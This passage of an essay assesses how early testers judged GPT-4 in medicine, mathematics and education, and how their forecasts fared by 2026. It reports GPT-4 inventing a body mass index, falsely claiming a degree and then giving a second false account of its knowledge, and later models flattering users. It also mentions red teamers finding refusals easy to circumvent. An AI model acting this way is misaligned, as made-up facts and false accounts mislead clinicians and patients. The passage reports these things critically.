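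They sensibly guarded against cherry-picking by printing mostly GPT-4's first answer instead of the best of several. But they still chose the questions, and they exaggerated in places. The book opens with an invented hospital shift, and they assure readers that GPT-4 could already do everything in it. In the story, GPT-4 looks up a patient's latest blood counts and cites a recently published trial. The real GPT-4's knowledge ended in September 2021, and it could see hospital records only if someone gave them to it.

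### A note about a student runner

In one example, Lee gave GPT-4 the transcript of a medical appointment from a public dataset and asked it to write the doctor's note. The patient, Meg, is a 20-year-old student who runs nine miles a day and thinks she is fat. Her doctor finds a slow pulse, an irregular heartbeat and downy hair on her back and arms, and weighs her without saying the result aloud.

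In autumn 2022, the early version of GPT-4 wrote that Meg was severely underweight, with a body mass index of 14.8. At her height that would be about 89 pounds, which is plausible, but her weight is nowhere in the transcript. Lee noticed that the model had made up the body mass index.

Lee then opened a separate session and asked GPT-4 to list any facts in the note that were missing from the transcript. It flagged the body mass index, but assumed the doctor had calculated it from Meg's weight and height. Lee was encouraged anyway. He suggests that clinics could use a second AI to check the work of the first, and of the doctor, with a person still reviewing the results.

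The second session missed more serious errors. When the doctor asks Meg whether she is feeling suicidal, she replies that she is busy and not concerned about happiness. GPT-4 recorded this as a denial. It also wrote that the doctor had discussed possible hospitalisation with Meg and her mother, although the transcript ends before her mother comes into the room.

The public version of GPT-4 also described Meg as "not suicidal", though it did not invent a body mass index. Lee is wrong to write that this note "looks fine, and indeed it is", because the next doctor to read it would think that Meg had answered the question. The mistake is in a passage about how carefully people need to check GPT-4's work, in a book with a doctor among its authors. A reader can catch an invented number fairly easily by looking for it in the transcript, but "not suicidal" is harder to notice because such notes usually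 include it.

GPT-4 could also respond badly to being corrected. When Lee asked the early version how it knew so much about metformin, a diabetes drug, it claimed to have a master's degree in public health. Lee objected, and it replied that it was "just messing around" and had looked the drug up on Google. This was presumably also false, since it had learned about metformin in training. The public version answered the same question correctly. Lee found that GPT-4 was better at spotting errors in a new session than at admitting them in the session where it had made them.

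Kohane remembers a "knockdown, drag-out fight" with the early model about biology, in which he brought references. He says its resistance made him trust it more, which is a natural reaction to a colleague. But a model can also argue firmly for a wrong answer, so whether it deserved more trust depended on how often it was right when it disagreed with him. He could not learn that from one argument.

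### The licensing questions

Lee and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly answered more than 90% of questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the three-step exam American doctors must pass to practise. Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's performance on the exam much more carefully in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*. Four of the five researchers worked at Microsoft and the fifth at OpenAI.

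The researchers bought two sets of official practice material, with 2,173 and 376 questions. Their software gave GPT-4 each question with its answer choices and made it reply with a single letter. They ran the test once with no examples and once with five solved questions in the prompt.

| | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, five examples | GPT-3.5, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger set | 83.8% | 86.7% | 53.6% |
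| Smaller set | 84.3% | 86.7% | 58.8% |

The pass mark is roughly 60%, so GPT-4 passed easily, though its overall scores were a little below the book's figure. Lee may have used different questions or an earlier version of the model. Nori and colleagues also tested the base model, which scored 3 to 5 points higher than the public one, so the later training seems to have made GPT-4 somewhat less accurate in medicine. OpenAI had found almost no difference between the two on its own set of exams.

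To check whether GPT-4 had memorised the questions, the researchers prompted it to reproduce test items and measured how closely its text matched the originals. With SQuAD, a public set of reading questions, it produced a 99% match 17% of the time. With the medical questions, it never matched half of the text. The medical questions were also behind a paywall, so OpenAI was less likely to have trained on them.

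This is decent evidence that GPT-4 was not answering the exam from memory, but Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss questions that were in the training data. A model might have memorized which answer goes with a particular set of symptoms without being able to reproduce the question.

About one question in seven referred to a photograph, chart or other image, which the researchers could not show to this text-only version of GPT-4. It still got about 70% of these right in the larger set and 80% in the smaller one. One question described a man with a ten-year history of heartburn after late or spicy meals and referred to a photograph of his oesophagus. GPT-4 chose the most common cause of acid reflux and wrote that the photograph was not needed.

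GPT-4 answered correctly, but only because the question's writer had already picked out the relevant facts. Real patients mention their heartburn along with unrelated problems, and a clinician has to work out what to ask next. Nori and colleagues warn of a "large gap" between doing well on exams and being useful in a clinic, and call for extreme caution where errors could harm patients.

They also found that GPT-4's confidence was a useful guide to whether its answers to these questions were right. When it gave its chosen answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar level of confidence, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time. The researchers could measure this only for multiple-choice answers, and a doctor reading Meg's note would see no probability beside "not suicidal".

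### Doctors with and without GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested in a randomised trial whether giving doctors GPT-4 made them better at diagnosis. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had also worked on the licensing study, was a co-author.

eWeek describes the participants as 26 fully trained doctors and 24 still in specialist training. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and the other half had only the usual resources. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients, and earlier researchers had kept them unpublished, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen them. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave points for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

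The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a plausible range from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 may have helped a little, but a large benefit is unlikely. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

Ethan Goh told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the team was surprised. If the doctors had just copied GPT-4's answers, they would apparently have done much better. The comparison is a bit unfair to them, because the researchers had written a careful prompt for GPT-4, while the doctors got no training in how to use it. The marking scheme also rewards complete answers, which a language model can write in seconds but a doctor short of time may not write. The estimate of GPT-4's lead over the unaided doctors was also very imprecise, ranging from 2 to 30 points.

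Sébastien Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, mentioned on Lee's podcast what was probably this trial. He remembered the scores as about 75% for doctors alone, 80% for doctors with ChatGPT and 90% for ChatGPT alone. His recollection makes GPT-4 sound more helpful to the doctors than it was.

GPT-4 has helped doctors more in other trials. Some of the same researchers later gave 92 doctors harder questions about how to manage a patient's care, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it. In Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave doctors 20 hours of training in using language models before a similar test of diagnosis. Doctors with the newer GPT-4o scored 71%, compared with 43% for those without it. The training is a plausible reason for the much larger benefit, but the unaided doctors also scored much lower than the American ones, so they had more room to improve. GPT-4o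 alone still scored about 11 points higher than the doctors who used it.

### Members of the public

In his foreword, Altman looks forward to GPT-4 helping the billions of people who lack decent healthcare. Many of them would have to use it without a doctor. Andrew Bean and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, tested how well ordinary people manage this in a randomised study that *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026.

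The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of medical problems, written by doctors. Each person had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o or one of two other language models. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

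The models named a relevant condition in roughly 70% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they worked alone. People often left important details out of their first message, and the models did not always ask for them. When a model did name a relevant condition, people left it out of their final answer about half the time. The models usually suggested several conditions, and people had trouble telling which one was right.

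Small differences in wording could greatly change the model's advice. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

These people were acting out a description, and someone with a real headache might try harder or know more about it. The models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. A better model could ask more questions and give one clear recommendation, which would probably recover some of the lost answers. But higher exam scores alone wouldn't help much, since these models already gave the right answer about 95% of the time when given the whole description.

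### Why the experts did not see the gap

Kohane explains his strong belief in GPT-4 with a story about his former student Atul Butte, a prominent medical researcher who was diagnosed with a rare tumour while Kohane was working on the book. Kohane gave GPT-4 the diagnosis and the tumour's mutations and asked about treatment. GPT-4 responded with a question about whether the diagnosis was right, because those mutations were not typical of that tumour. The diagnosis was wrong, and Butte's doctors changed the treatment. Kohane now tells Microsoft Research that it would be "moral malpractice" for someone with cancer in the family not to check the genetics with GPT-4.

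This is an impressive result, and more useful than a correct exam answer. But Kohane had advantages that Bean's participants lacked. He knew that the mutations mattered and had a list of them, he could judge whether GPT-4's objection made sense, and he knew people who could act on it. He would probably have dismissed a silly objection in seconds, whereas a frightened patient might have spent weeks pursuing it. One success also doesn't show how often GPT-4 would question a correct diagnosis.

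An expert who tries the model is therefore measuring something close to what it can do alone. The expert gives it a complete description, as the exam question did for the man with heartburn, and recognises the right answer when it appears. These are the two steps where Bean's participants went wrong, and Kohane does them so easily that he has little reason to notice them.

Knowing medicine was not enough for the doctors in Goh's trial to use GPT-4 well, though. Jonathan Chen, one of the researchers, told the *New York Times* that only a fraction of them realised they could paste in the whole case and ask for a full answer. Others asked it narrow questions, as if it were a search engine. His colleague Adam Rodman said that doctors tended to disregard answers they disagreed with. Lee and Kohane had used the model for months, so they knew how to ask. They were also looking for answers that went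 beyond what they knew, while a busy doctor who already has a diagnosis in mind may be looking for agreement.

Even an expert can misjudge GPT-4 after trying only one prompt. Kohane and several colleagues described a short but otherwise healthy boy to GPT-4 and told it to act as a children's hormone specialist. It gave good reasons to prescribe growth hormone. In a separate session, they told it to act for an insurance company, and it gave what Kohane considered scientifically better reasons not to. A specialist who had tried only the first prompt would probably have rated the fluent, well-argued answer highly.

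Kohane thinks part of the solution is to stop making doctors type questions. Giving a model the right context takes a lot of mental effort, he says, and it interrupts the doctor's own thinking. He wants a system that listens all the time and steps in when it has something to add.

A study in Kenya gives this idea some support. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that used GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes in the background and warn them of possible mistakes. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records. This is better evidence than tests on written cases because the patients were real. However, the patients did not report significantly better results, and OpenAI helped run the study of its own product.

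### What the authors got right and wrong

In 2025 Lee, Goldberg and Kohane met twice on the podcast to go over their predictions. They think they were right that paperwork would be the first use. Software that listens to an appointment and drafts the note has spread faster than almost any other medical technology Kohane can think of, even though hospitals have to pay for it themselves. They also think they were right that patients would like how the models write to them.

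Whether the software saves time is less clear. Goldberg has heard from many doctors who finish work earlier because of it, but Kohane says trials have found no such benefit. He suspects that doctors in a trial check each note more carefully than they would in ordinary use because they know someone is watching. If so, some of the time doctors save comes from skipping the careful review that the book calls for, and a mistake like the one in Meg's note would be more likely to reach a patient's record.

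They also completely missed that models would soon accept images, which has been very useful in medicine, and that a model might flatter its users. The version they knew had scolded Lee for asking it to impersonate Kohane. Flattery is especially dangerous in diagnosis, because a model that agrees with a mistaken doctor is no use as a second opinion.

Lee's main criticism is that they were "fixated" on the individual doctor, nurse or patient and hardly thought about hospitals as a whole. Early access probably encouraged this, because one person trying GPT-4 in a chat window can judge whether it writes a good referral letter, but not whether a clinic that uses it to write a thousand letters treats its patients any sooner. In 2025, Goldberg knew of no sign that AI was shortening patients' treatment, and Kohane said he would be surprised if it had measurably improved the quality of care across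 Harvard's hospitals.

Lee and Goldberg had also expected more to happen by then. Lee thought many more hospitals would be using AI to catch errors such as wrong doses. Goldberg was frustrated that so little had reached people without doctors, which had been one of the book's greatest hopes. Kohane partly disagreed with her, saying that people with a health problem now routinely ask AI about it, often because they face a long wait for a doctor. The slow adoption had not made them doubt the technology much. Lee said he would want his own doctor to use it for a complex or mysterious case, and Kohane said cautious people like him had been "so incredibly wrong" about how fast AI would improve.

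Lee is more critical of how people test it. He told Microsoft Research that when they wrote the book, the best evaluation they had was a score on the licensing exam, and that two years later evaluation "hasn't gotten that much deeper".

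## Forecasts by early users about mathematics and schooling

By December 2026, the forecasts about mathematics by early users Terence Tao and Sébastien Bubeck had proved largely right. Bill Gates and Sal Khan, also early users, expected AI to transform schooling, but it had not yet done so.

### A trustworthy co-author by 2026

In 2006 Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He was one of the twenty experts whom Horvitz invited to try GPT-4 confidentially. In *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, an essay dated 12 June 2023 for Horvitz's anthology, Tao expected that by 2026 AI, "when used properly", would be a "trustworthy co-author" of research in mathematics and many other fields, provided it worked together with formal proof verifiers, internet search and symbolic mathematics software.

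GPT-4 itself was not a trustworthy co-author. Tao wrote that language models often produced nonsensical mathematics in a fluent style that hid the signs he normally used to spot a hopeless argument. He had to read the output line by line to tell whether it had any substance. But even the nonsense often contained relevant concepts, and an expert could sometimes turn it into a correct argument.

Formal verifiers address this weakness. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a programming language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier steps and a few axioms, regardless of how persuasive the proof sounds.

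The closest match to Tao's wording is probably a proof that Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu announced in November 2026. They showed that the Euler equations, which describe an idealised fluid without friction, can break down after a finite time. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that they wrote a readable proof with heavy AI assistance and that a Lean version also exists.

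AI models have also helped to find mistakes. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

How far mathematicians can trust the AI depends on what they check. Torres cites work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with friction. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so checking the proof in Lean gave no reason to trust the written version. This doesn't refute Tao, who said "when used properly", but proper use requires a lot of work from the human co-author.

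In other ways AI has gone beyond the forecast. In *Math 2.0*, slides from October 2026, Tao writes that people increasingly need no special expertise to get solutions to open problems from AI. Most of the 377 results that OpenAI released that month came from a single prompt, so the AI did more than a co-author would. The forecast's claim about "many other fields" has held up less well. Tao's slides contrast the progress in mathematics with AI's performance on tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data.

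Tao was also right to predict controversies, painful disruptions and heated debates, though this was a much safer prediction. In September 2026 he and 24 other Fields medallists signed a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which says that AI companies harm mathematics by using open problems as a benchmark.

### Bubeck and the Riemann hypothesis

Bubeck said on Microsoft Research's podcast in March 2023 that GPT-4 could not prove theorems that people did not know how to prove. He thought it was "plausible" that AI would eventually do so, but was not certain. He then asked what would happen if "GPT-5 proves the Riemann hypothesis", perhaps in Lean, and no human could understand the concepts in the proof.

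Bubeck forecast only that AI might prove new theorems, which was correct. He used his imagined case about the Riemann hypothesis to ask what mathematicians want from a proof, and he gave it no date or probability. It would be generous to call it a prediction, though it came very close to what happened.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, this is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from the negative even numbers, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is ½. This limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. There is a standard formula for estimating how many primes there are up to a number *x*, and if the hypothesis is true, then for all but small values of *x*:

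error < √*x* × ln(*x*) ÷ 8π

For example, there are nearly 38 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by less than about 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. There was no readable paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

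Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts had already vetted its statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people confirmed that the code compiled. Two separate tools then confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, rather than a version made trivial by a changed definition. Finally, several independent programs checked the proof in case Lean had a bug.

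Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said of the situation, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). This is very like the case Bubeck had imagined.

The model was Claude, not GPT-5, and a human expert had guided it for months. Alpöge chose the approach, although he says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

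People may also come to understand the proof. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. It was available two days after the announcement, though it still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. Tao's first impression was that the argument uses a lot of modern number theory, so experts at least have somewhere to start.

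Bubeck had guessed that such a theorem would count as proven, but wondered whether this was what people wanted. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that this one is not. That seems too strict, because mathematicians can now safely use the Riemann hypothesis in other proofs. But they usually also want to know why a theorem is true, and they have not yet learned this from the Lean code.

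### How much early access helped in mathematics

Tao's essay came out three months after GPT-4's public release, when any mathematician could have tried the model and seen the same mixture of nonsense and useful hints. Early access had given him more time with it, but no information that others still lacked.

Much of Tao's forecast also drew on ideas he had long held. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) recounts that he told a panel in 2014 that mathematicians might one day work in groups of hundreds and have computers check their results. The other panellists were incredulous. GPT-4 did not exist for another eight years, so this part of his thinking came from his knowledge of mathematics and software.

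Some informed people without access were more cautious. In February 2022, before GPT-4 existed, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded their odds that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One event doesn't prove that either number was unreasonable, but Tao's forecast looks better. The comparison favors Tao a bit, because he wrote sixteen months later and had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4.

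Forecasters with much better models may also have been too cautious. By January 2026 the public could use models far stronger than GPT-4, but the next few months were still hard to predict. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions from that month, including one that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. The forecaster decided within months that this was wrong, then found on closer inspection that the result was more ambiguous.

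In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* called the Riemann hypothesis "an unreasonable challenge" for Claude. An unreleased version had failed to prove it, but had improved a known result about how many of the zeta function's zeros lie where Riemann expected. Alpöge announced the full proof a little over three months later. Anthropic had not said that a proof was impossible, but it evidently didn't expect one soon, even with access to one of the most advanced models.

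There is therefore little evidence that early access made the mathematical forecasts good. It may have persuaded Tao to take language models seriously, but the most important part of his forecast was his condition about verifiers, and he did not need GPT-4 to think of that.

### Bill Gates and the biology exam

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made one forecast before he saw GPT-4 and others afterwards. He had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016. In mid-2022, according to SHRM's reprint of *The Age of AI has Begun* (2023), he challenged them to train an AI to pass the AP Biology exam without training it for the particular questions. He thought this would be a real breakthrough because the exam requires critical thinking. He expected the work to take two or three years, but GeekWire's *Bill Gates calls recent AI breakthroughs the biggest tech advance* reports that OpenAI finished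 it in a few months.

GPT-4 got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right and also answered six open-ended ones. According to Gates's account, quoted in OODA Loop's *Bill Gates Weighs In on the Opportunities and Responsibilities*, an outside expert gave it a 5, the highest grade.

Gates's estimate was badly wrong, mostly because he didn't know what OpenAI already had. The company finished training GPT-4 that August, so the model was probably already in training when he set the challenge. Early access would have helped a great deal, because the question was what an existing model could do, and anyone with access could have tested it on sixty biology questions in an afternoon.

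His later forecasts were about what AI would do for students. In the same essay, dated 21 March 2023, he expected AI to revolutionise teaching and learning "in the next five to 10 years". That period ends between March 2028 and March 2033, so it is too early to call this forecast wrong.

Gates was more specific at an education conference in April 2023, where he said that within 18 months AI would act as a teacher's aide and give feedback on writing. It could do so by October 2024, but GPT-4 could already comment on an essay when he spoke, so the forecast was not very risky. He also expected AI to become as good a tutor as any human, but gave no date. The title of LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, from September 2026, suggests that this had not happened.

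Gates has since become more worried. In August 2026, he wrote that the tool that would let people learn more than ever "could also lead to many people learning less", according to Education Week's *Bill Gates' Stark Warning on AI in Education* (2026). This is compatible with his earlier optimism about what the technology makes possible, but his forecast of what students will do with it has changed.

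### Khan's tutor for every student

Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, went further than Gates. In a TED talk in spring 2023, he said that AI was about to bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen" by giving every student on the planet an excellent personal tutor. His organisation had been building such a tutor, Khanmigo, since before GPT-4's release, so he knew the product unusually well but also had a strong reason to promote it.

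He gave no deadline, so the forecast could still come true, but the evidence so far is disappointing. In *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, Barshay (2026) reports on a large study of Khan Academy's mathematics program. Students with access to Khanmigo did no better than students who used only the ordinary practice. The comparison is a fair test of the tutor because it separates the effect of the AI from the effect of doing more exercises.

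As Barshay's headline suggests, it is difficult to choose how a tutor like this should respond. If it gives students the answers, they can finish their work without learning anything, but if it replies with questions, as a good human tutor often would, they may ignore it. A human tutor can notice that a student has given up and try something else, and may also be harder to ignore.

Good evidence on AI tutors has been slow to arrive. *One Click Away*, a 2026 working paper on a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools, describes its results as some of the first large-scale experimental evidence.

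There is too little evidence of this kind to conclude that AI tutors don't work. Some may already work well for certain students or subjects, and newer models might be better at keeping bored students interested. But three and a half years after Khan's talk, nobody has shown the kind of gain that "biggest positive transformation" implies.

An April interview with Khan in the education publication Chalkbeat was headlined "Why Sal Khan's AI revolution hasn't happened yet, according to Sal Khan". Audrey Watters, a longtime critic of educational technology, links to it in *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too* (2026). She points out that Khan had earlier predicted a revolution in "personalized learning", which she thinks was not very different from the AI one.

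Watters wrote this in hindsight, but other sceptics made the argument in advance. Justin Reich of MIT argued in his 2020 book *Failure to Disrupt* that technology alone would not transform education, because schools tend to fit new tools into what they already do. Reich had not seen ChatGPT or GPT-4, but he has so far been closer to the truth than Khan. The argument continued in December 2024, when Bailey and Warner (*AI Tutors*, 2024) debated the claims in Khan's book about AI and education.

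Reich's method also has a weakness, because someone who predicts that each new technology will change schools very little will usually be right but will miss the exception if one comes. Even so, the record of earlier technologies was a better guide to the first three years than a promising demonstration.

Early access helped so little here because Khan Academy's staff could test whether GPT-4 explained fractions patiently without giving away the answer, but not whether thousands of students in remedial classes would choose to talk to it day after day. Khan Academy's years of experience with how students use optional help were probably more relevant than anything it learned from the model before March 2023.

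### Why a correct forecast does not vindicate a description of GPT-4

Bubeck thought GPT-4 was intelligent and that its successors might prove new theorems, which they did. But the Riemann proof came from a different company's model more than three years later, and it is very little evidence of what was going on inside GPT-4 when it drew a unicorn.

A correct forecast supports a description only if the forecast was less likely to come true if the description was wrong. In terms of probability:

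new odds = old odds × (chance of the outcome if the description is right ÷ chance of the outcome if it is wrong)

Suppose someone is undecided about whether GPT-4 really understood mathematics. They put the chance of AI proving major theorems by 2026 at 60% if it did and 50% if it didn't. When AI does prove them, the odds that GPT-4 understood mathematics should rise from even to 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 55%. The numbers are invented, but the two chances should probably be fairly close, because there were good reasons to expect progress in mathematics even if GPT-4 was mostly reciting.

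Tao gives some of these reasons in *Math 2.0*. A computer can check a proof, mathematics needs no laboratory, and a huge amount of it is already digital. AI companies can therefore train models on problems whose answers a program can check. Someone who thought GPT-4 understood nothing could have predicted rapid progress from these facts alone.

Tao and Bubeck show how loosely opinions of GPT-4 were connected to forecasts about later AI. Bubeck thought the model had a real, though incomplete, general intelligence, while Tao thought its mathematics was often nonsense, with some useful hints. Both correctly expected later AI to contribute to new mathematics. Tao had the lower opinion of GPT-4, but his forecast was much more precise, with a year and conditions attached.

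The same caution applies to forecasts that go wrong. Khanmigo could fail to improve students' results because few of them asked it for help, even if GPT-4 explained algebra well to those who did.

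## What early access revealed and how it misled: the cases compared

People with early access were mostly right about what GPT-4 did. They were worse at comparing it with people and other tools, and their forecasts were mixed. These are 16 of their main judgments, with what later evidence suggests about each:

| Kind | Who | Judgment | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Microsoft team | It can draw recognisable objects in code | Held up |
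| Report | Microsoft team | It plans badly | Held up |
| Report | Katz and colleagues | It gets about 76% on the bar exam's multiple-choice part | Held up almost exactly |
| Report | ARC | It cannot replicate on its own | Held up |
| Report | Labenz | The "safety" version's refusals are easy to get around | Held up |
| Report | Red team | It is poor at exploiting security flaws | Too low, once researchers gave a later version tools |
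| Comparison | OpenAI | It is in the top 10% on the bar exam | Too high |
| Comparison | Bubeck | It is superhuman at coding | Too high for hard problems |
| Comparison | Labenz | It comes close to experts on routine tasks | Probably too high for finished work |
| Comparison | Red team | It saves time on weapons research | Unsettled |
| Comparison | Red team | It can rival human propagandists | Partly supported |
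| Interpretation | Microsoft team | It has a very advanced theory of mind | Weaker after outside tests, but unsettled |
| Interpretation | Microsoft team | It is an early form of AGI | Depends on the definition |
| Forecast | Tao | AI will be a trustworthy co-author in mathematics by 2026 | Largely right |
| Forecast | Lee and colleagues | Paperwork will be the first big use in medicine | Right |
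| Forecast | Khan | AI will bring education's biggest positive transformation | No sign of it yet |

Five of the six reports of what GPT-4 did held up, and the sixth, the red team's report on hacking, made GPT-4 look weaker than it was. None of the five comparisons with people has held up in full, and the mistaken ones all made GPT-4 look stronger than it was. A tester can report what a model did just by observing it, but comparing it with lawyers or programmers also requires knowing how well those people perform, which early access to GPT-4 didn't show.

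The sample is small. The judgments come from about eight people or teams, and some overlap, since Labenz and ARC both belonged to the red team. Most of the 50 or more red teamers never published their judgments, and those who did may have had the most striking things to say. Some of the labels are also debatable, since "it plans badly" is partly an interpretation of why GPT-4 failed certain tasks. Reports may also prove accurate more often simply because they claim less.

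### What early access gave

Testers could ask whatever they liked and follow up on surprising answers. The Microsoft team came up with its horn test this way, and no standard set of questions would have included it. Katz and colleagues instead used an ordinary bar exam, so Martínez could later run the same test, and theirs is the result that others reproduced most exactly.

Months of use helped when testers repeated the same request. Labenz tried one prompt for tricking people on each new version, so he could see when OpenAI had fixed the problem. But he formed his main opinion of GPT-4's power within two days, and the next hundreds of hours seem to have added examples without changing it. The bar exam team produced a more reliable result in far less time.

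The early versions also refused very little. This let Labenz and other red teamers see what GPT-4 would do for someone with bad intentions, which a user of the public version could discover only by getting around its refusals. The early versions had less of an advantage for measuring ability. The public model got the same bar exam score, and the launch version did better than the early one on ARC's tasks.

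Finally, testers could compare GPT-4 directly with older models. Labenz saw on the first night that GPT-4 was a big improvement. He was right, but a model could be far better than text-davinci-002 without being nearly as good as a dentist. However, another red teamer saw no improvement over GPT-3, and some of OpenAI's own staff were unexcited after using the awkward base model.

### What made GPT-4 look better than it was

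People tend to remember successes that make good stories. Kohane's story about his friend's cancer diagnosis is one, and he would probably have forgotten a silly objection. But early testers did not just forget the bad answers. His co-author Lee noticed and published a body mass index that GPT-4 had invented, and the Microsoft team reported many failures.

Early testers rarely counted GPT-4's failures. Labenz described dozens of consultations but gave no failure rate. Secrecy doesn't excuse the omission, because a tester can count failures alone. The Microsoft team did count them for arithmetic, and its percentages are much easier to interpret than its enthusiasm about GPT-4's answer to a puzzle about stacking eggs.

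The secrecy of the training data made results least reliable when the test was familiar, such as the story about the cat and the basket. Testers could partly avoid this problem by choosing questions that were probably too new to be in the data, as the bar exam team did with its essays.

Secrecy also kept out people who could have corrected mistakes. The Microsoft researchers could discuss their findings only with each other. But ARC's small team also worked on the model before its release, and it reached a sober conclusion. ARC had chosen tasks that GPT-4 could clearly fail, which may have mattered more than the number of people involved.

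In these cases, commercial ties seem to have affected what people emphasised more than what they measured. The obvious explanation for Khan's forecast is that he was launching a tutor built on GPT-4. Two of the four bar exam researchers worked for a company selling a GPT-4 product, but their multiple-choice score was correct. OpenAI itself published the poor programming contest rating that contradicts Bubeck's claim of "superhuman" ability.

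Some testers clearly enjoyed being first. Labenz stayed up for hours after OpenAI's email arrived, and Bubeck called his talks "First Contact". There is little evidence that this enjoyment biased their judgment, and Tao, who also had confidential access, was much less impressed.

### How people generalise from one good answer

The GPT-4 cases can't show which of these influences mattered most, because most testers were subject to several at once. Experiments can isolate parts of the problem. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to guess how it will do on another.

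Researchers recruited people online and, without naming the model, asked them how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Each person then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 sets of tasks that included law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimates. A correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, had little effect on what people expected in arithmetic. But people did generalise between questions that seemed related, consistently enough that a small language model could predict when they would.

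This way of generalising works fairly well for people, because someone who can solve hard calculus problems can usually solve easier ones. It can go wrong with a language model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and a stronger one that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who sees the stronger model's successes might trust it with all three subjects. If the user gives it equal numbers of problems in each, it will get a third wrong. The weaker model will get everything right, because the user will give it only arithmetic.

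To find out whether this happens with real models, the researchers estimated what people would expect of eight of them after seeing one answer, and compared this with how the models actually did. Their score depends on the cost of a mistake. If *b* is a person's confidence that the model will be right, the person earns:

*b* if the model is right, and *α* × (1 − *b*) if it is wrong

If a wrong answer matters *α* times as much to someone as a right one, they should use the model only when their confidence, *b*, is at least *α* ÷ (1 + *α*). That threshold is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99.

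At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 matched people's expectations better than any other model, scoring 0.569 out of 1. At the 99% threshold, it had the worst score, 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a short interaction with a large model can make people overconfident about it.

The result is fairly weak. The difference between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, and GPT-4 still had the best score at the 90% threshold, so the problem appears only when mistakes are extremely serious. The expectations also came from the small model's predictions of how people would react. Early testers asked far more than one question, so they had more chance to learn where GPT-4 went wrong.

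But asking many questions helps only if some of them could reveal the gap, as the altered cat stories did.

Vafa's data also suggest that people take failures into account. The small model predicted that people would change their estimates 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a correct one.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

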